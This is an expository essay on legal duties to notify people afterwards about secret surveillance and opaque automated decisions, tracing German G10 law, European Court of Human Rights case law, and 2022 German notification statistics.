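# Notifying people after the fact about secret or opaque AI decisions

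## What a duty to notify afterwards is meant to do

After-the-fact notification means telling a person, once a secret measure or decision is over, that an authority applied it to them. The practice comes from wiretapping law. Police and intelligence services cannot warn people whose calls they are about to intercept, so some countries require them to tell those people later, once doing so can no longer harm the operation. Automated systems now raise the same problem on a larger scale. Public bodies use them to search travel, financial and other records for signs of crime, fraud or danger. When a search picks someone out for attention, the result is called a match, and that person rarely hears of it. A duty to notify should give them a chance to object.

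Alek Schott's case shows what happens without a duty to notify. In March 2022 Schott, of Houston, was driving home from a business trip to Carrizo Springs, Texas. Outside San Antonio a sheriff's deputy, Joel Babb, pulled him over for drifting across the line at the edge of the road. Deputies held him for more than an hour, searched his truck and found nothing. Tau and Burke (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, that the deputies were acting on a request from the US Border Patrol. Federal agents knew that Schott had spent the night in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border and had met a colleague there in the morning. The Border Patrol runs a network of cameras that read licence plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles whose route looks suspicious. It is not clear whether the algorithm flagged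 Schott. Babb testified only that federal agents watch travel patterns through plate scans and other surveillance technology.

Schott could not appeal against the tip, because he did not know that anyone had given one, but he could dispute the alleged lane violation. The Institute for Justice's *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023) began with video footage of him staying in his lane, and with a county policy of using traffic stops to search drivers without suspicion. It named two deputies, the sheriff and the county as defendants, but no federal agency. The Border Patrol's part came out through testimony and documents in that lawsuit. The Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) reports that a jury found the county liable on 28 September 2026. Putman's *Federal jury finds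 Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (2026) reports that the verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. Schott won after four and a half years, on the part of the case that he had been able to observe during the stop.

A Montana officer stopped Kyle Olson one night in May, told him the reason was an obstructed licence plate, and charged him with driving under the influence. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) describes a document that prosecutors later had to hand over, according to which a Border Patrol "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Team" had looked at Olson's financial activity and prompted the stop. Both men learned of the tip because litigation forced the release of documents. A driver whom deputies search and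 send home, and who does not sue, will never see such documents. Even a prosecution may not produce them, since former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had even proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details of its covert plate readers.

### Covert and opaque decisions

A covert decision is one that the affected person does not know was made. An opaque decision is one that the person may know about but whose grounds they cannot see or follow. The Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of principles from 2022, gives examples of both. In one, an older client with disabilities lost Medicaid-funded home care through an opaque decision. The client knew about the loss, but the lawyer could not find out the reason until a witness mentioned in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm. In another, officials opened a child welfare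 investigation based on a covert algorithmic risk score. The parent knew about the investigation, but officials never told the parent that they were collecting data for a score.

Schott's stop had the same two layers, plus a false explanation. This is awkward for the law, because the person has something to contest but may spend years contesting the wrong thing.

The Council of Europe's *Transparency and Accountability*, part of a handbook on AI and social services, distinguishes intentional opacity, as when a company protects its intellectual property, from intrinsic opacity, where the system is too complicated for anyone without advanced digital skills to understand. It also points to a partial remedy. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights, has sometimes shifted the burden of proof to the authorities when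 they alone know what happened. This helps people who have already reached a court, but only notification can help those who don't know they have a case to bring. If the notice gives no explanation, the decision is no longer secret but is still opaque, because the recipient knows that something happened but cannot tell why.

Notice can also come before a decision or with it. Notice beforehand lets people prepare, refuse or stay away; in Illinois a private company must give written notice before it collects someone's biometric data. Notice with the decision lets people respond while it still matters, so US lenders who refuse credit must send the applicant their reasons. The White House wanted notice before or during the use of an automated system, and an explanation with the decision or soon afterwards. But it made an exception for law enforcement and national security where it described notice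 as standard practice, for instance when someone makes a video recording. A search for smugglers fails if they get a warning, so notice can only come afterwards. That is too late to prevent the search of a truck, but it can lead to a corrected file, compensation or a better decision next time.

Secrecy is also why the authority must inform people without being asked. Many data protection laws give people a right to see their files on request, but people won't ask unless they suspect something. De Hert and Boehm note in *The Rights of Notification after Surveillance is over* that the EU's 1995 data protection directive already obliged ordinary data users to inform people whether or not they applied for access. The directive did not cover processing for security purposes, where people are least likely to suspect anything.

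### The chain from a record to a correction

For notification to put an error right, seven things have to happen in order.

1. Somebody records the decision. Babb belonged to a WhatsApp group with federal agents and deleted the chat from his phone; Schott's lawyers recovered only some of the messages. In similar chats from 2025 that Tau and Burke obtained, one participant had switched on automatic deletion.
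2. The authority identifies the person. A plate reader captures a vehicle, whose owner and driver may be different people.
3. Somebody lifts the secrecy. An official has to decide that telling the person will no longer do harm. The Border Patrol's parent agency told the Associated Press that it does not detail its use of plate readers "for national security reasons".
4. The notice arrives. The longer the secrecy lasts, the more likely it is that the person has moved.
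5. The recipient understands what the authority did and what they can do about it. The Medicaid client's own lawyer could not work out the first of these.
6. The recipient contests the decision. Luis Barrios owns a trucking company whose driver Texas police stopped at the Border Patrol's request. He estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees to clear the driver's name and recover the trailer, in a case that ended without charges.
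7. A body with the necessary power examines the case and corrects the error.

The share of wrongly flagged people who end up with a correction is the product of the seven links' probabilities of holding, each measured among the cases that got past the earlier links. If every link held nine times in ten, about 48 per cent of those people (0.9⁷) would get a correction; at eight times in ten, about 21 per cent would. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is a reason for caution about reforms that perfect a single link, such as a clearer letter, which can't help a driver whose match nobody recorded.

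### Where the duty came from

The duty took shape in West Germany as a correction to a law that forbade all notification. That law, the G10 Act of 1968, lets the intelligence services intercept post and telecommunications. Its drafters argued that surveillance works only if the target does not know about it, and concluded that "notification to this person is out of the question". The quotation and the rest of this early history are in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), in which five German lawyers, including a judge and a prosecutor, challenged the act.

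The drafters' argument holds while the surveillance is running but is much weaker once it has stopped. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised this on 15 December 1970, when it struck down the ban on notification for cases in which the authorities could inform the person without jeopardising the purpose of the measure. Ministers then had to consider whether they could tell the person, both when a measure ended and at intervals afterwards. More than seven years after the ruling, the Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Rechtsausschusses* (1978), a report from the West German parliament's legal affairs committee, recommended writing the duty into the act.

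From there the idea moved to the European level, which has two separate legal systems. One is that of the Council of Europe, an organisation of states distinct from the EU. Its European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty of 1950, protects private life in Article 8 and guarantees an effective remedy in Article 13, meaning a real chance to have a violation of rights examined and put right. The other is EU law, which the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets. EU law includes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed most uses of personal data in the EU since 2018.

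The Council of Europe addressed police computers in its *Recommendation No. R (87) 15* (1987). Principle 2.2 covers data that police have collected and stored about someone without that person's knowledge. Unless the police delete the data, they should tell the person, "where practicable", that they hold it, as soon as doing so is no longer likely to prejudice the purpose of police activities. Under other principles, people should be able to see their police file and have mistakes corrected, both in the file and, as far as possible, in all the accompanying documents. If the police refuse access, people should be able to appeal to an independent body.

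De Hert and Boehm, who favour a general duty to notify, overstate the recommendation when they describe it as "requiring" notification after surveillance. It is not binding, and Principle 2.2 applies to the holding of data and does not mention decisions. Police who followed it to the letter would tell a driver like Schott that they had information about him, but they would not have to tell him that a program had picked him out. If they erased his data after the fruitless search, they would not have to tell him anything. Erasure protects his privacy, but it also removes the notice he would need to begin a challenge.

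The words "where practicable" weaken the duty further. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Memorandum to Recommendation No. R (87) 15* (1987) says they were added with street videos and similar mass surveillance in mind, where police gather information on many people, and it expects the police to decide what is practicable. The exception is therefore widest for the kind of screening that algorithms have since made easy.

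Some governments would not accept even this much. Ireland and Switzerland reserved their positions on the whole recommendation, and Switzerland also abstained. The United Kingdom reserved its position on Principle 2.2 and on another principle, which dealt with sensitive data. A minister, Peter Lloyd, explained why in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1990). After consulting chief police officers, the government thought that notification could be undesirable even where it was practicable, for instance if a former suspect might alert an associate. Disclosure was supposed to wait until it could no longer prejudice police work, a condition the government considered "unrealistic and impractical". Yet German ministers had been applying a very similar test to intelligence surveillance since 1970.

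### Redress, deterrence and discovery

People who defend notification have three different benefits in mind, and the benefits do not depend on the same links.

Redress for the individual is the oldest aim. The German Constitutional Court reasoned in 1970 that people cannot challenge an interference with their rights if they do not know about it. Redress is also the most demanding aim, because all seven links must hold for the particular person whom the authority wronged. The early German experience was discouraging. The Bundestag committee recorded that people who received a notice could already go to court and that, according to the federal government, none ever had. Some members doubted that courts could help much, because they expected that secrecy of the underlying files would usually prevent a judge from establishing whether the surveillance had been lawful, except where it had affected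 an unsuspected person by mistake. The committee still decided to add a sentence to the bill confirming that people could go to court once notified, partly because the administrative courts had found a way to limit the government's reliance on secret files.

A duty to notify is also meant to deter officials from making careless decisions. An official who expects the target to learn of a decision, and perhaps to sue, has a reason to take more care over it. This can work even if few people contest decisions, as long as officials believe that some might. But the same committee worried that more frequent lawsuits would make the authorities more reluctant to notify, and an official who dislikes scrutiny can keep fewer records, as the self-deleting chats in Texas suggest. Deterrence therefore seems likely only where someone other than the official making the decision controls both the record and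 whether to notify.

Of the purposes of notice, finding faults in the system requires the least from each person notified. One well-documented complaint can expose a defect that affects thousands of people, provided that somebody looks beyond the single case. The White House described a benefits system that had wrongly refused people because of data entry errors and other flaws, which came to light only when someone demanded an explanation of how the system worked. Notice could also help test the Border Patrol's programme, because accounts of its accuracy differ. One former agent told Tau and Burke that his work on travel patterns had found contraband 85 per cent of the time, while a former official from another sector knew of no successful interdiction based on plate patterns alone. Babb, after finding nothing in Schott's truck, said this happens "nine times out of 10". Letters to the drivers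 would not settle the disagreement, but they would let people with an innocent explanation come forward, and somebody could start counting false alarms. The count would not include smugglers whom the system missed, since they would get no letter and have no reason to complain.

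## How the Strasbourg court ties notice to a remedy

The European Convention on Human Rights does not mention notification, but since 1978 judges in Strasbourg have derived a duty to notify people after surveillance from Article 8, on private life, and Article 13, on effective remedies. A state must tell people about secret surveillance insofar as they would otherwise have no way to get it examined. Governments can therefore comply either by notifying people or by giving them a way to get surveillance examined that doesn't depend on notice, in which case they never have to notify anyone.

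### The argument in *Klass*

The German lawyers who challenged the G10 Act accepted that the state may sometimes intercept calls in secret. They objected that it did not have to tell people afterwards, which kept them from going to court. In *Klass* the judges unanimously found no violation.

1. While officials order and carry out surveillance, the target cannot know about it and so cannot complain. Other procedures must protect the target during that time, preferably under a judge.
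2. Once the surveillance has ended, the target could take part in a review. But there is "in principle little scope for recourse to the courts" unless somebody tells the target what happened.
3. A state cannot safely tell everyone. The danger behind the surveillance may last for years or even decades, and a notice could give away working methods, fields of operation and possibly agents.
4. If Article 8 permits the surveillance, silence afterwards cannot in itself breach Article 8, because secrecy is what makes the surveillance effective.
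5. Article 13 cannot take back what Article 8 allows. It requires a remedy that is "as effective as can be", given the need for secrecy.

Step 4 is the weak step, because secrecy after an operation serves a purpose only where one of the dangers in step 3 is real. The result still holds because the Constitutional Court had imposed a duty to notify in 1970. Anyone who received a notice could ask an administrative court to review the surveillance, sue for damages, demand the destruction or return of documents and, if these failed, go to the Constitutional Court. People who merely suspected surveillance could complain to the G10 Commission, though the government conceded that this would help only in exceptional cases. The Strasbourg court found these remedies sufficient when taken together.

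It is therefore hard to tell how the court would have judged a law with no duty to notify. It declined to decide whether the Convention itself implies a right to be informed. It also assumed that German officials were applying the law properly, since nobody had shown otherwise.

### A German rule becomes a European standard

The next German case, *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), involved something close to an automated match. Under an amended G10 Act, the foreign intelligence service searched telecommunications for catchwords. Two applicants, one of them a journalist, argued that they had very likely used such words in their work and so had their conversations recorded. The European Court of Human Rights, by a majority, declared the complaint inadmissible.

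The Strasbourg court relied on two features of the German rules about notice. Germany's Constitutional Court had narrowed the exception for data destroyed within three months, so that the intelligence service could withhold notice permanently only if nobody had used the data before they were destroyed. The G10 Commission, which is independent of the intelligence services, could also decide whether a person should receive notice.

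The judges also turned the duty that *Klass* had described in German law into a general principle. *Weber and Saravia* stated that once notice can no longer jeopardise the purpose of the surveillance, information "should, however, be provided to the persons concerned". The judges cited *Klass*, among other authority, as though it had already laid down this principle.

At the same time, the court made Article 13 harder to use. In *Klass*, the article had protected everyone who claimed that a state had violated their rights, but by 2006 the case law required an "arguable claim". Because the privacy complaints in *Weber and Saravia* had failed, the judges held that the applicants had no arguable claim and did not examine their separate complaint about the lack of notice. Someone who complains about not being notified therefore first has to show at least an arguable violation of Article 8.

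In *Association for European Integration and Human Rights and Ekimdzhiev v. Bulgaria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered a law that never allowed anyone to be notified of secret surveillance. The Bulgarian government argued that *Klass* had approved exactly this, but the court disagreed. It found that the rules for authorising surveillance, which normally required a judge's warrant, offered substantial safeguards if officials followed them strictly. The court found fault with the stages after authorisation. No independent body checked what the services did with a warrant, and the interior minister, who took part in ordering surveillance, also supervised it. Officials could not lawfully disclose even whether a warrant existed, so people could find out only through a prosecution or a leak.

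Figures in the judgment show how rarely a prosecution would have revealed the surveillance. Bulgarian prosecutors had counted more than 10,000 warrants over about two years, but material from only 267 or 269 of them, less than 3 per cent, had been used in criminal proceedings. The court found violations of both Article 8 and Article 13. Since it listed the lack of notice as one defect among several, the judgment does not establish that this defect alone would have been enough for a violation.

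The judges also mentioned a remedy that could be available even while surveillance continues. A body could hear a complaint in secret, give no reasons and never reveal whether anyone had watched the complainant. Bulgaria offered no such remedy, though the United Kingdom did.

### A tribunal in place of a letter

British law did not require the authorities to tell people at any point that their communications had been intercepted. Kennedy, who campaigned against miscarriages of justice after his own high-profile murder case, believed that the authorities were intercepting his calls to intimidate him. He complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which concluded that no unlawful interception had taken place. This could mean that nobody had intercepted his calls, or that somebody had done so lawfully. The government would "neither confirm nor deny" interception, because it feared that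 potential targets would learn how to avoid it.

In *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation, partly because anyone who suspected interception could apply to the tribunal without first being notified. The tribunal's members were senior judges or experienced lawyers who could see secret files and order officials to hand over documents. If they upheld a complaint, they could cancel a warrant, have the intercepted material destroyed and award compensation. The court also relied on reports by a separate surveillance commissioner, which contained no sign of deliberate abuse.

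This follows from the second step in *Klass*, where notice mattered because people could not start proceedings without it. If suspicion is enough to start them, and the tribunal can read files that the complainant cannot, a remedy no longer depends on notice. But the tribunal does little for somebody who suspects nothing, and it would not satisfy a person who wants to know what happened unless they win.

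In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, a panel of seventeen judges that hears the court's most important cases, compared different countries' systems. It approved of German notice and of the British tribunal. It recalled that in Bulgaria and Romania the lack of any notice had made the available remedies "theoretical and illusory". Russia never notified people either. Someone who had learned of an interception could request information about the data, but the law gave them no way to learn of it. Prosecutors supervised interception, but their reports were confidential, and the government produced no example of a prosecutor stopping or remedying a breach. The court found a violation of Article 8.

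These cases show two models. In one, the authority notifies people, who can then go to an ordinary court. In the other, the authority does not notify them, but a tribunal with access to the files hears anyone who suspects surveillance. Writing before *Zakharov*, De Hert and Boehm thought the Strasbourg court was becoming more favourable to a general duty to notify, although it had hesitated to impose one. They pointed to Belgium, where the Constitutional Court ruled in 2011 that the secret service law was unconstitutional because it contained no active duty to notify. Under *Kennedy*, a strong enough tribunal would probably have satisfied the Strasbourg court without notification.

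### Why the judges cooled on notice in 2021

The court moved further from a general duty to notify on 25 May 2021, when the Grand Chamber ruled on bulk interception by Britain and Sweden. In bulk interception, an intelligence service taps cables that carry large volumes of international traffic, without beginning from a suspect. It filters the traffic with search terms called selectors, such as an email address, and passes the results to analysts.

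In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a remedy which does not depend on notice can be effective in bulk interception, and that in some circumstances it may protect people better than notice does. It reasoned that a national security exception can leave a duty to notify with little practical effect, and that bulk interception mostly targets people abroad, so the authorities may know who someone is but not where to reach them. Where there is no notice, the court requires the body that hears complaints to be independent of the executive, to let the complainant argue the case as far as possible, and to give reasoned decisions that bind the authorities.

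The change shows in two of the checklists in the European Court of Human Rights' *Terrorism Surveillance measures* (2025), a digest by the court's registry that does not bind the judges. The list for legislation on secret surveillance, taken from *Zakharov*, ends with notification and available remedies. The eight-point list for bulk interception omits notification and ends with independent review after the event.

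Sweden's experience supports the judges' first reason. Swedish law required the signals intelligence agency to inform people if it had used search terms that related directly to them, but because of secrecy the agency had apparently never done so. People could ask a supervisory body to check whether the agency had intercepted their communications, but they could not get a reasoned decision from it. This was one of the defects that led the court to find a violation in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*.

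Still, the judges' reasons concern how well notice works in practice and do not show that people are better off not knowing. An authority that uses a security exception to avoid notifying people could also be slow to give a tribunal its files. A tribunal adds somebody outside the authority who can demand those files, but a body that supervises notification, as in Germany, could also demand them.

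According to the court's *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the United Kingdom also lost its case, unanimously on bulk interception, but not for failing to notify people. The court objected that a minister, rather than an independent body, authorised the interception, and that warrant applications did not have to name the categories of selectors. *Big Brother Watch* explains that before adding a selector, an analyst had to pick a justification from a drop-down menu and type why the search was necessary and proportionate. An outside commissioner could inspect these records afterwards. If a selector pointed to an identifiable person, the judges also wanted a separate check inside the agency before anyone used it. Such a check can stop a bad search before it produces a match, whereas a notification letter comes too late to do so.

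### Bulgaria again, and Poland

Mihail Ekimdzhiev, the lawyer who had won the Bulgarian case in 2007, went back to Strasbourg in 2012 with another lawyer and two organisations. The European Court of Human Rights ruled more than nine years later, in *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022). By then Bulgaria had set up a supervisory bureau and introduced notification, but only for people the authorities had put under surveillance unlawfully. The court considered this notification too narrow and again found that the law did not protect people adequately.

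A rule of this kind requires the supervisor to decide in advance the question that the recipient would want to put to a court. If the supervisor wrongly concludes that the surveillance was lawful, the person is not told and cannot object. A duty to notify people only of an algorithm's false matches would have the same problem. It would leave out the people whose matches nobody in the authority had recognised as false, and they have the most to gain from being told.

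In the Polish case, five people, including a human rights lawyer and staff of campaigning organisations, complained about laws on surveillance and the storage of communications data. They argued that people who believed they were under surveillance had no way to complain and have its lawfulness reviewed. The judges unanimously found three violations of Article 8, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release on *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland*, *Right to respect for private life of applicants who complained* (2024). Courthouse News reported that a 2016 national security law had freed the Polish authorities from having to inform anyone. Notes from Poland reported in *Polish surveillance law violates human rights rules* (2024) that the law also did not require courts to confirm a reasonable suspicion before authorising surveillance.

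| Case | Duty to notify | Remedy for people who only suspect surveillance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Klass* (1978) | Once harmless | G10 Commission, in exceptional cases | No violation |
| *Weber and Saravia* (2006) | Once harmless | G10 Commission | Inadmissible |
| First Bulgarian case (2007) | None | None | Violation of Articles 8 and 13 |
| *Kennedy* (2010) | None | Tribunal | No violation |
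| *Zakharov* (2015) | None | None that worked | Violation of Article 8 |
| *Big Brother Watch* (2021) | None | Tribunal | Violation of Article 8, on other grounds |
| *Centrum för rättvisa* (2021) | Unused in practice | Review without a reasoned decision | Violation of Article 8 |
| *Ekimdzhiev* (2022) | Only if unlawful | None that worked | Violation of Article 8 |
| *Pietrzak* (2024) | None | None that worked | Violation of Article 8 |

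Every system that the court upheld had working notice or an open tribunal. An open tribunal was not always enough, since the court ruled against Britain's bulk interception regime in 2021 even though Britain had one. None of these states lost solely because it failed to notify. The court has not declared a free-standing right to notice, so a lawyer would have to argue for one.

### Who may complain without proof

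Secrecy also creates a problem of access to the Strasbourg court itself. To challenge a law under the Convention, people must have victim status, which normally means that the state has applied the law to them, and a person under secret surveillance cannot show this.

In *Klass*, the judges relaxed the condition that applicants show they were personally affected. Germany said it had never intercepted the applicants' communications, but the judges let the case proceed because the law exposed every user of the post and telephone to possible surveillance, and that threat could itself discourage people from communicating freely. Otherwise, a state could have blocked complaints by not telling people they had been watched.

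Judge Pinheiro Farinha agreed with the outcome but, in a separate opinion, doubted that the act applied directly to everybody, because it required a minister or state authority to make a specific decision against a particular person. He added that a law permitting exploratory or general surveillance would apply directly. Software that screens a whole population without any prior decision about an individual resembles that kind of surveillance.

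Later judgments turned this into a sliding test, which the court's registry summarises from *Zakharov*. The judges ask whether the law could cover the applicant, and then whether the country offers an effective remedy. If there is no effective remedy, anyone the law could cover may complain without showing any particular risk. Otherwise, applicants must show that their personal situation puts them at potential risk. In *Centrum för rättvisa* the possibility of bulk interception was enough, because Swedish remedies had several limitations.

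*Kennedy* shows how little an applicant may have to prove under the stricter version. The European Court of Human Rights found that the applicant had not shown a reasonable likelihood of interception, since neither his murder case nor his campaigning appeared to be a lawful ground for it. But he was alleging that the authorities had acted without lawful grounds, and the court could not rule that out. In *Weber and Saravia*, the court left victim status undecided because it was going to reject the complaint anyway.

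People who learn about surveillance through a prosecution can establish victim status more easily. In *A.L. and E.J. v. France* (2024), the police had extracted user data from a closed communications network. The court held that being arrested and charged based on those data was enough for victim status. It did not require the applicants to admit that they had used the network, because that would have forced them to incriminate themselves. They still lost because they had not first tried the remedy available in France.

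Relaxing the victim-status requirement partly makes up for missing notice. It also gives governments a reason to improve their remedies, since a country with good ones faces fewer complaints about its laws in the abstract. But applicants who rely on it receive a ruling on the law and may never find out whether anyone watched them. In the 2007 case, the Bulgarian applicants asked for new legislation within six months or, failing that, 5,000 euros in damages. The judges awarded them 1,000 euros for costs and left the legislation to Bulgaria, which they trusted to comply in good time, but Ekimdzhiev won a second case fourteen and a half years later.

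### From interception to automated decisions

Nearly all of this case law is about communications. Whether it applies to other kinds of data matters to a driver flagged by a plate reader or a benefit claimant given a secret risk score.

The court registry's digest lists GPS tracking of a car and the storage of fingerprints and DNA among the measures that interfere with private life under Article 8. In *Manukyan v. Armenia* (November 2025), the court also found an interference in the security services' collection and storage of personal information, and in serious threats involving its use. In older cases on secret files, *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000) and *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v. Sweden* (2006), the court applied Article 13 as well. Under that article, an objective control mechanism may be enough while a measure remains secret, but once it comes to light the person must have a remedy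 within a reasonable time.

The court's closest case to automated identification concerns a protester on the Moscow underground. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled with a life-sized cardboard figure of a political activist holding a banner about the activist's prosecution. Zalnieriute's case note *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) reports his claim that the police used facial recognition to identify him from a Telegram channel and camera footage, and a few days later used live facial recognition to find and arrest him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to announce his one-man demonstration.

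Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition. The Strasbourg judges accepted that they had, partly because Russian law did not oblige the police to record its use or to give the person concerned access to such a record. The judges found violations of Article 8 and of Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. Russia had set no limits on facial recognition and no detailed rules on who could authorise it, what could happen to the data or who would supervise it. The judges also considered it far too intrusive to use against a peaceful protester.

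In Glukhin v. Russia, the court did not decide whether the police must tell people after facial recognition has identified them. Glukhin already knew the police had found him, because they had arrested him. The court also declined to say whether the technology is justifiable in general. The judgment confirms that secret automated identification needs strong safeguards, but leaves open whether notice must be one of them.

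The case for including notice is a fairly strong inference from *Klass*, because the claim that people cannot go to court about something they do not know is not specific to telephone surveillance. The court has already extended its surveillance safeguards to one neighbouring field, holding in *Ekimdzhiev* that they apply, with the necessary adjustments, when authorities obtain stored communications data such as records of who called whom. The judgment examines notification separately for such data.

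The inference is weaker where an agency searches records it already holds lawfully, because a government could argue that running a program over them adds little to the intrusion. But in its bulk interception cases, the court held that the interference with private life grows as the process moves from collecting data to examining a particular person's communications. By analogy, a search that discards a driver's record within a second would require less protection than a match that sends a deputy after the truck. The court has not decided this point for travel, tax or welfare records.

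The tribunal model transfers less well to AI decisions than notice does. It relies on people who already suspect something, as Kennedy did after years of conflict with the authorities. A driver who believes that he drifted over a line has no reason to apply to a surveillance tribunal. The judges' 2021 reasons for preferring a tribunal are also much weaker for domestic decisions, because a welfare office knows where its claimants live and a decision about housing benefit rarely involves foreign intelligence. For covert decisions of this sort, the reasoning in the case law seems to favour notice, though a government could still rely on *Kennedy* to argue for a tribunal instead.

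Zalnieriute objects to the whole approach. She accuses the court of "procedural fetishism", meaning that it concentrates on safeguards and assumes the surveillance itself is acceptable. She expects the court to be more lenient towards Western democracies than it was towards Russia, and cites *Big Brother Watch* as evidence. A duty to notify is open to this criticism, because notifying people can make an unjustifiable system look respectable. But the objection only partly fits *Glukhin*, because the judges held there that the use of facial recognition was disproportionate, which better procedures would not have changed.

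In February 2025, the court found violations of Article 8 in *Denysyuk and Others v. Ukraine* and *Romanchenko and Kharazishvili v. Georgia*, two cases about what people should be able to see once they know about surveillance. The registry cites both for the principle that refusing to disclose the surveillance authorisation without a valid reason prevents a person from having the measure reviewed by an independent tribunal. An automated match may have no warrant behind it, so the nearest equivalent would be the rule or score that singled the person out, though extending the principle that far is again an inference.

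## How Germany decides whom to tell, and what the figures show

Germany's duty to notify is now in section 12 of the G10 Act. The Strasbourg judges accepted this duty in *Klass* and turned it into a general principle in *Weber and Saravia*. A parliamentary oversight panel publishes yearly counts of notification decisions, so outsiders can check how often the intelligence services notify people. In 2022 the authorities decided to notify about one in six of the people whose interception cases they reviewed.

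Three federal services use the act: the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz (BfV), which works inside Germany, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), which gathers intelligence abroad, and the military counter-intelligence service. To intercept one person's post, calls or messages, a service normally needs factual grounds to suspect that the person is planning, is committing or has committed an offence listed in the act, such as working as an agent for a foreign intelligence service. An order lasts up to three months, and the service can apply to renew it. An order can also cover people whom nobody suspects, if they probably pass on messages for the suspect or if the suspect uses their phone. German statistics list these contacts separately from the suspects.

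Except in urgent cases, the G10 Commission has to approve an interception before it starts. According to the Bundestag's *G 10-Kommission* (2025), the commission takes no instructions and decides whether each interception is permissible and necessary. Its members can see all the files, the stored data and the programs that process them, and they can enter the services' offices at any time. The commission later decides whether the people affected can be left uninformed for longer. It knows the cases well by then, but it has an awkward interest in them, because anyone notified can ask a court to rule that an interception the commission approved was unlawful.

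### From the end of an interception to a notice

Under section 12, the authorities must in principle tell the person once the interception has ended. They may defer notification if they cannot rule out a danger to the purpose of the interception, or if they can foresee wider harm to the interests of the federation or of one of the German states.

If the BfV stopped intercepting a woman's calls on 1 March 2021, the authorities could defer notifying her until 1 March 2022 without the commission's consent. After that, they needed its consent, and the commission set how long the further deferral could last. From 1 March 2026, the commission could decide that the authorities would never tell her, but only if it found unanimously that one of the two grounds still applied after five years and would almost certainly continue to apply.

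Notification is therefore much easier to defer than to rule out permanently. A single member of the commission can block final non-notification, but the person still isn't notified, because the case stays deferred. Section 12 sets no deadline for the authorities to notify everyone. One would expect such a rule to leave many people waiting and produce few final refusals, and the 2022 figures show this pattern.

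The figures come from the *Bericht über die Durchführung des Gesetzes* (2024) by the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, a panel of Bundestag members that oversees the intelligence services and appoints the G10 Commission. The report also gives typical reasons for deferring notification. A service may want to resume the interception, or it may still be watching the person by other means, such as physical observation. For a suspect's contacts, the usual reason is that they are presumably still close to the suspect or to others in the suspect's circle. How long a contact waits therefore depends on someone else's conduct and on a relationship the service can only presume is still close, even if the contact has done nothing wrong.

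### Why the courts stay closed until then

Section 13 bars people from challenging an individual interception in court until the authorities have notified them. Otherwise, a spy could sue on mere suspicion to find out whether an intelligence service was listening. Article 10 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, permits this by letting a body appointed by parliament take the place of the courts in such cases.

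The federal government (Bundesregierung) defended the arrangement in *Informationsumfang im Berichtswesen zu Eingriffen der Nachrichtendienste in die Grundrechte* (2026), its answer to questions from the opposition party Die Linke. Die Linke had written that judicial control of the intelligence services was largely missing. The government replied that the law only postpones court review, and that the commission meanwhile offers protection equivalent to a court's. This reply is accurate for people who eventually receive a notice, but the postponement is permanent for anyone the authorities have decided never to tell.

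Deferring notification thus keeps the person out of court as well as uninformed. During the first year, the authorities can do this to someone who might sue them without the commission's consent. After that, the commission's control over further deferral also gives it control over access to a judge, which may be the most important thing it does for people who don't know they need to go to court.

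People who merely suspect an interception can still complain to the commission, which examines the case and tells them the result. The commission received only nine complaints in 2022, and the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium did not publish the outcomes.

The courts had three lawsuits before them in 2022, all about interceptions from earlier years. They dismissed one and left two undecided.

### The decisions of 2022

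In 2022 the authorities reviewed whether they could notify 1,158 people and institutions that the intelligence services had stopped monitoring. Of these, 566 were suspects and 592 were contacts. The services had monitored them in 195 operations, of which the BfV ran 186, the BND six and the military service three.

The authorities decided to notify 187 of them. They could not notify 143, for instance because the phone line was registered to a fictitious person, the user could not be fully identified, or the person had died. They deferred notification for 761. The commission agreed that the remaining 67 would never be notified.

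The services must also notify people about two less intrusive measures: demanding customer data from airlines, banks, postal companies and telecommunications providers, and using a device that locates or identifies a mobile phone. The device imitates a mobile phone mast, so nearby phones try to register with it and reveal the identification number on their SIM cards. A service can then ask the network operator who holds the number. In 2022 the authorities made 244 decisions about notifying people of these measures, which concerned 448 people. Nobody complained or sued over either measure that year.

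A much smaller group of 16 people came from searches of international communications.

| Measure | People reviewed | Notify | Unable to notify | Defer | Never notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception of individuals | 1,158 | 187 (16%) | 143 (12%) | 761 (66%) | 67 (6%) |
| Data requests and phone-locating devices | 448 | 88 (20%) | 25 (6%) | 305 (68%) | 30 (7%) |
| Searches of international communications | 16 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

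Adding the rows together could count the same person twice, because the services often request data before or alongside an interception.

The table counts decisions that the authorities took in one year, so the 16 per cent is not the share of all monitored people who learn of their surveillance. The people under surveillance in that year were a very different group. The services were intercepting the communications of 13,952 suspects and 528 contacts in the first half of 2022, and of 8,322 suspects and 566 contacts in the second half. In the first half of 2018 there were only 399 suspects. According to the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, the increase came mainly from a single BND operation against Islamist terrorism, which began in 2018 and ran into 2022.

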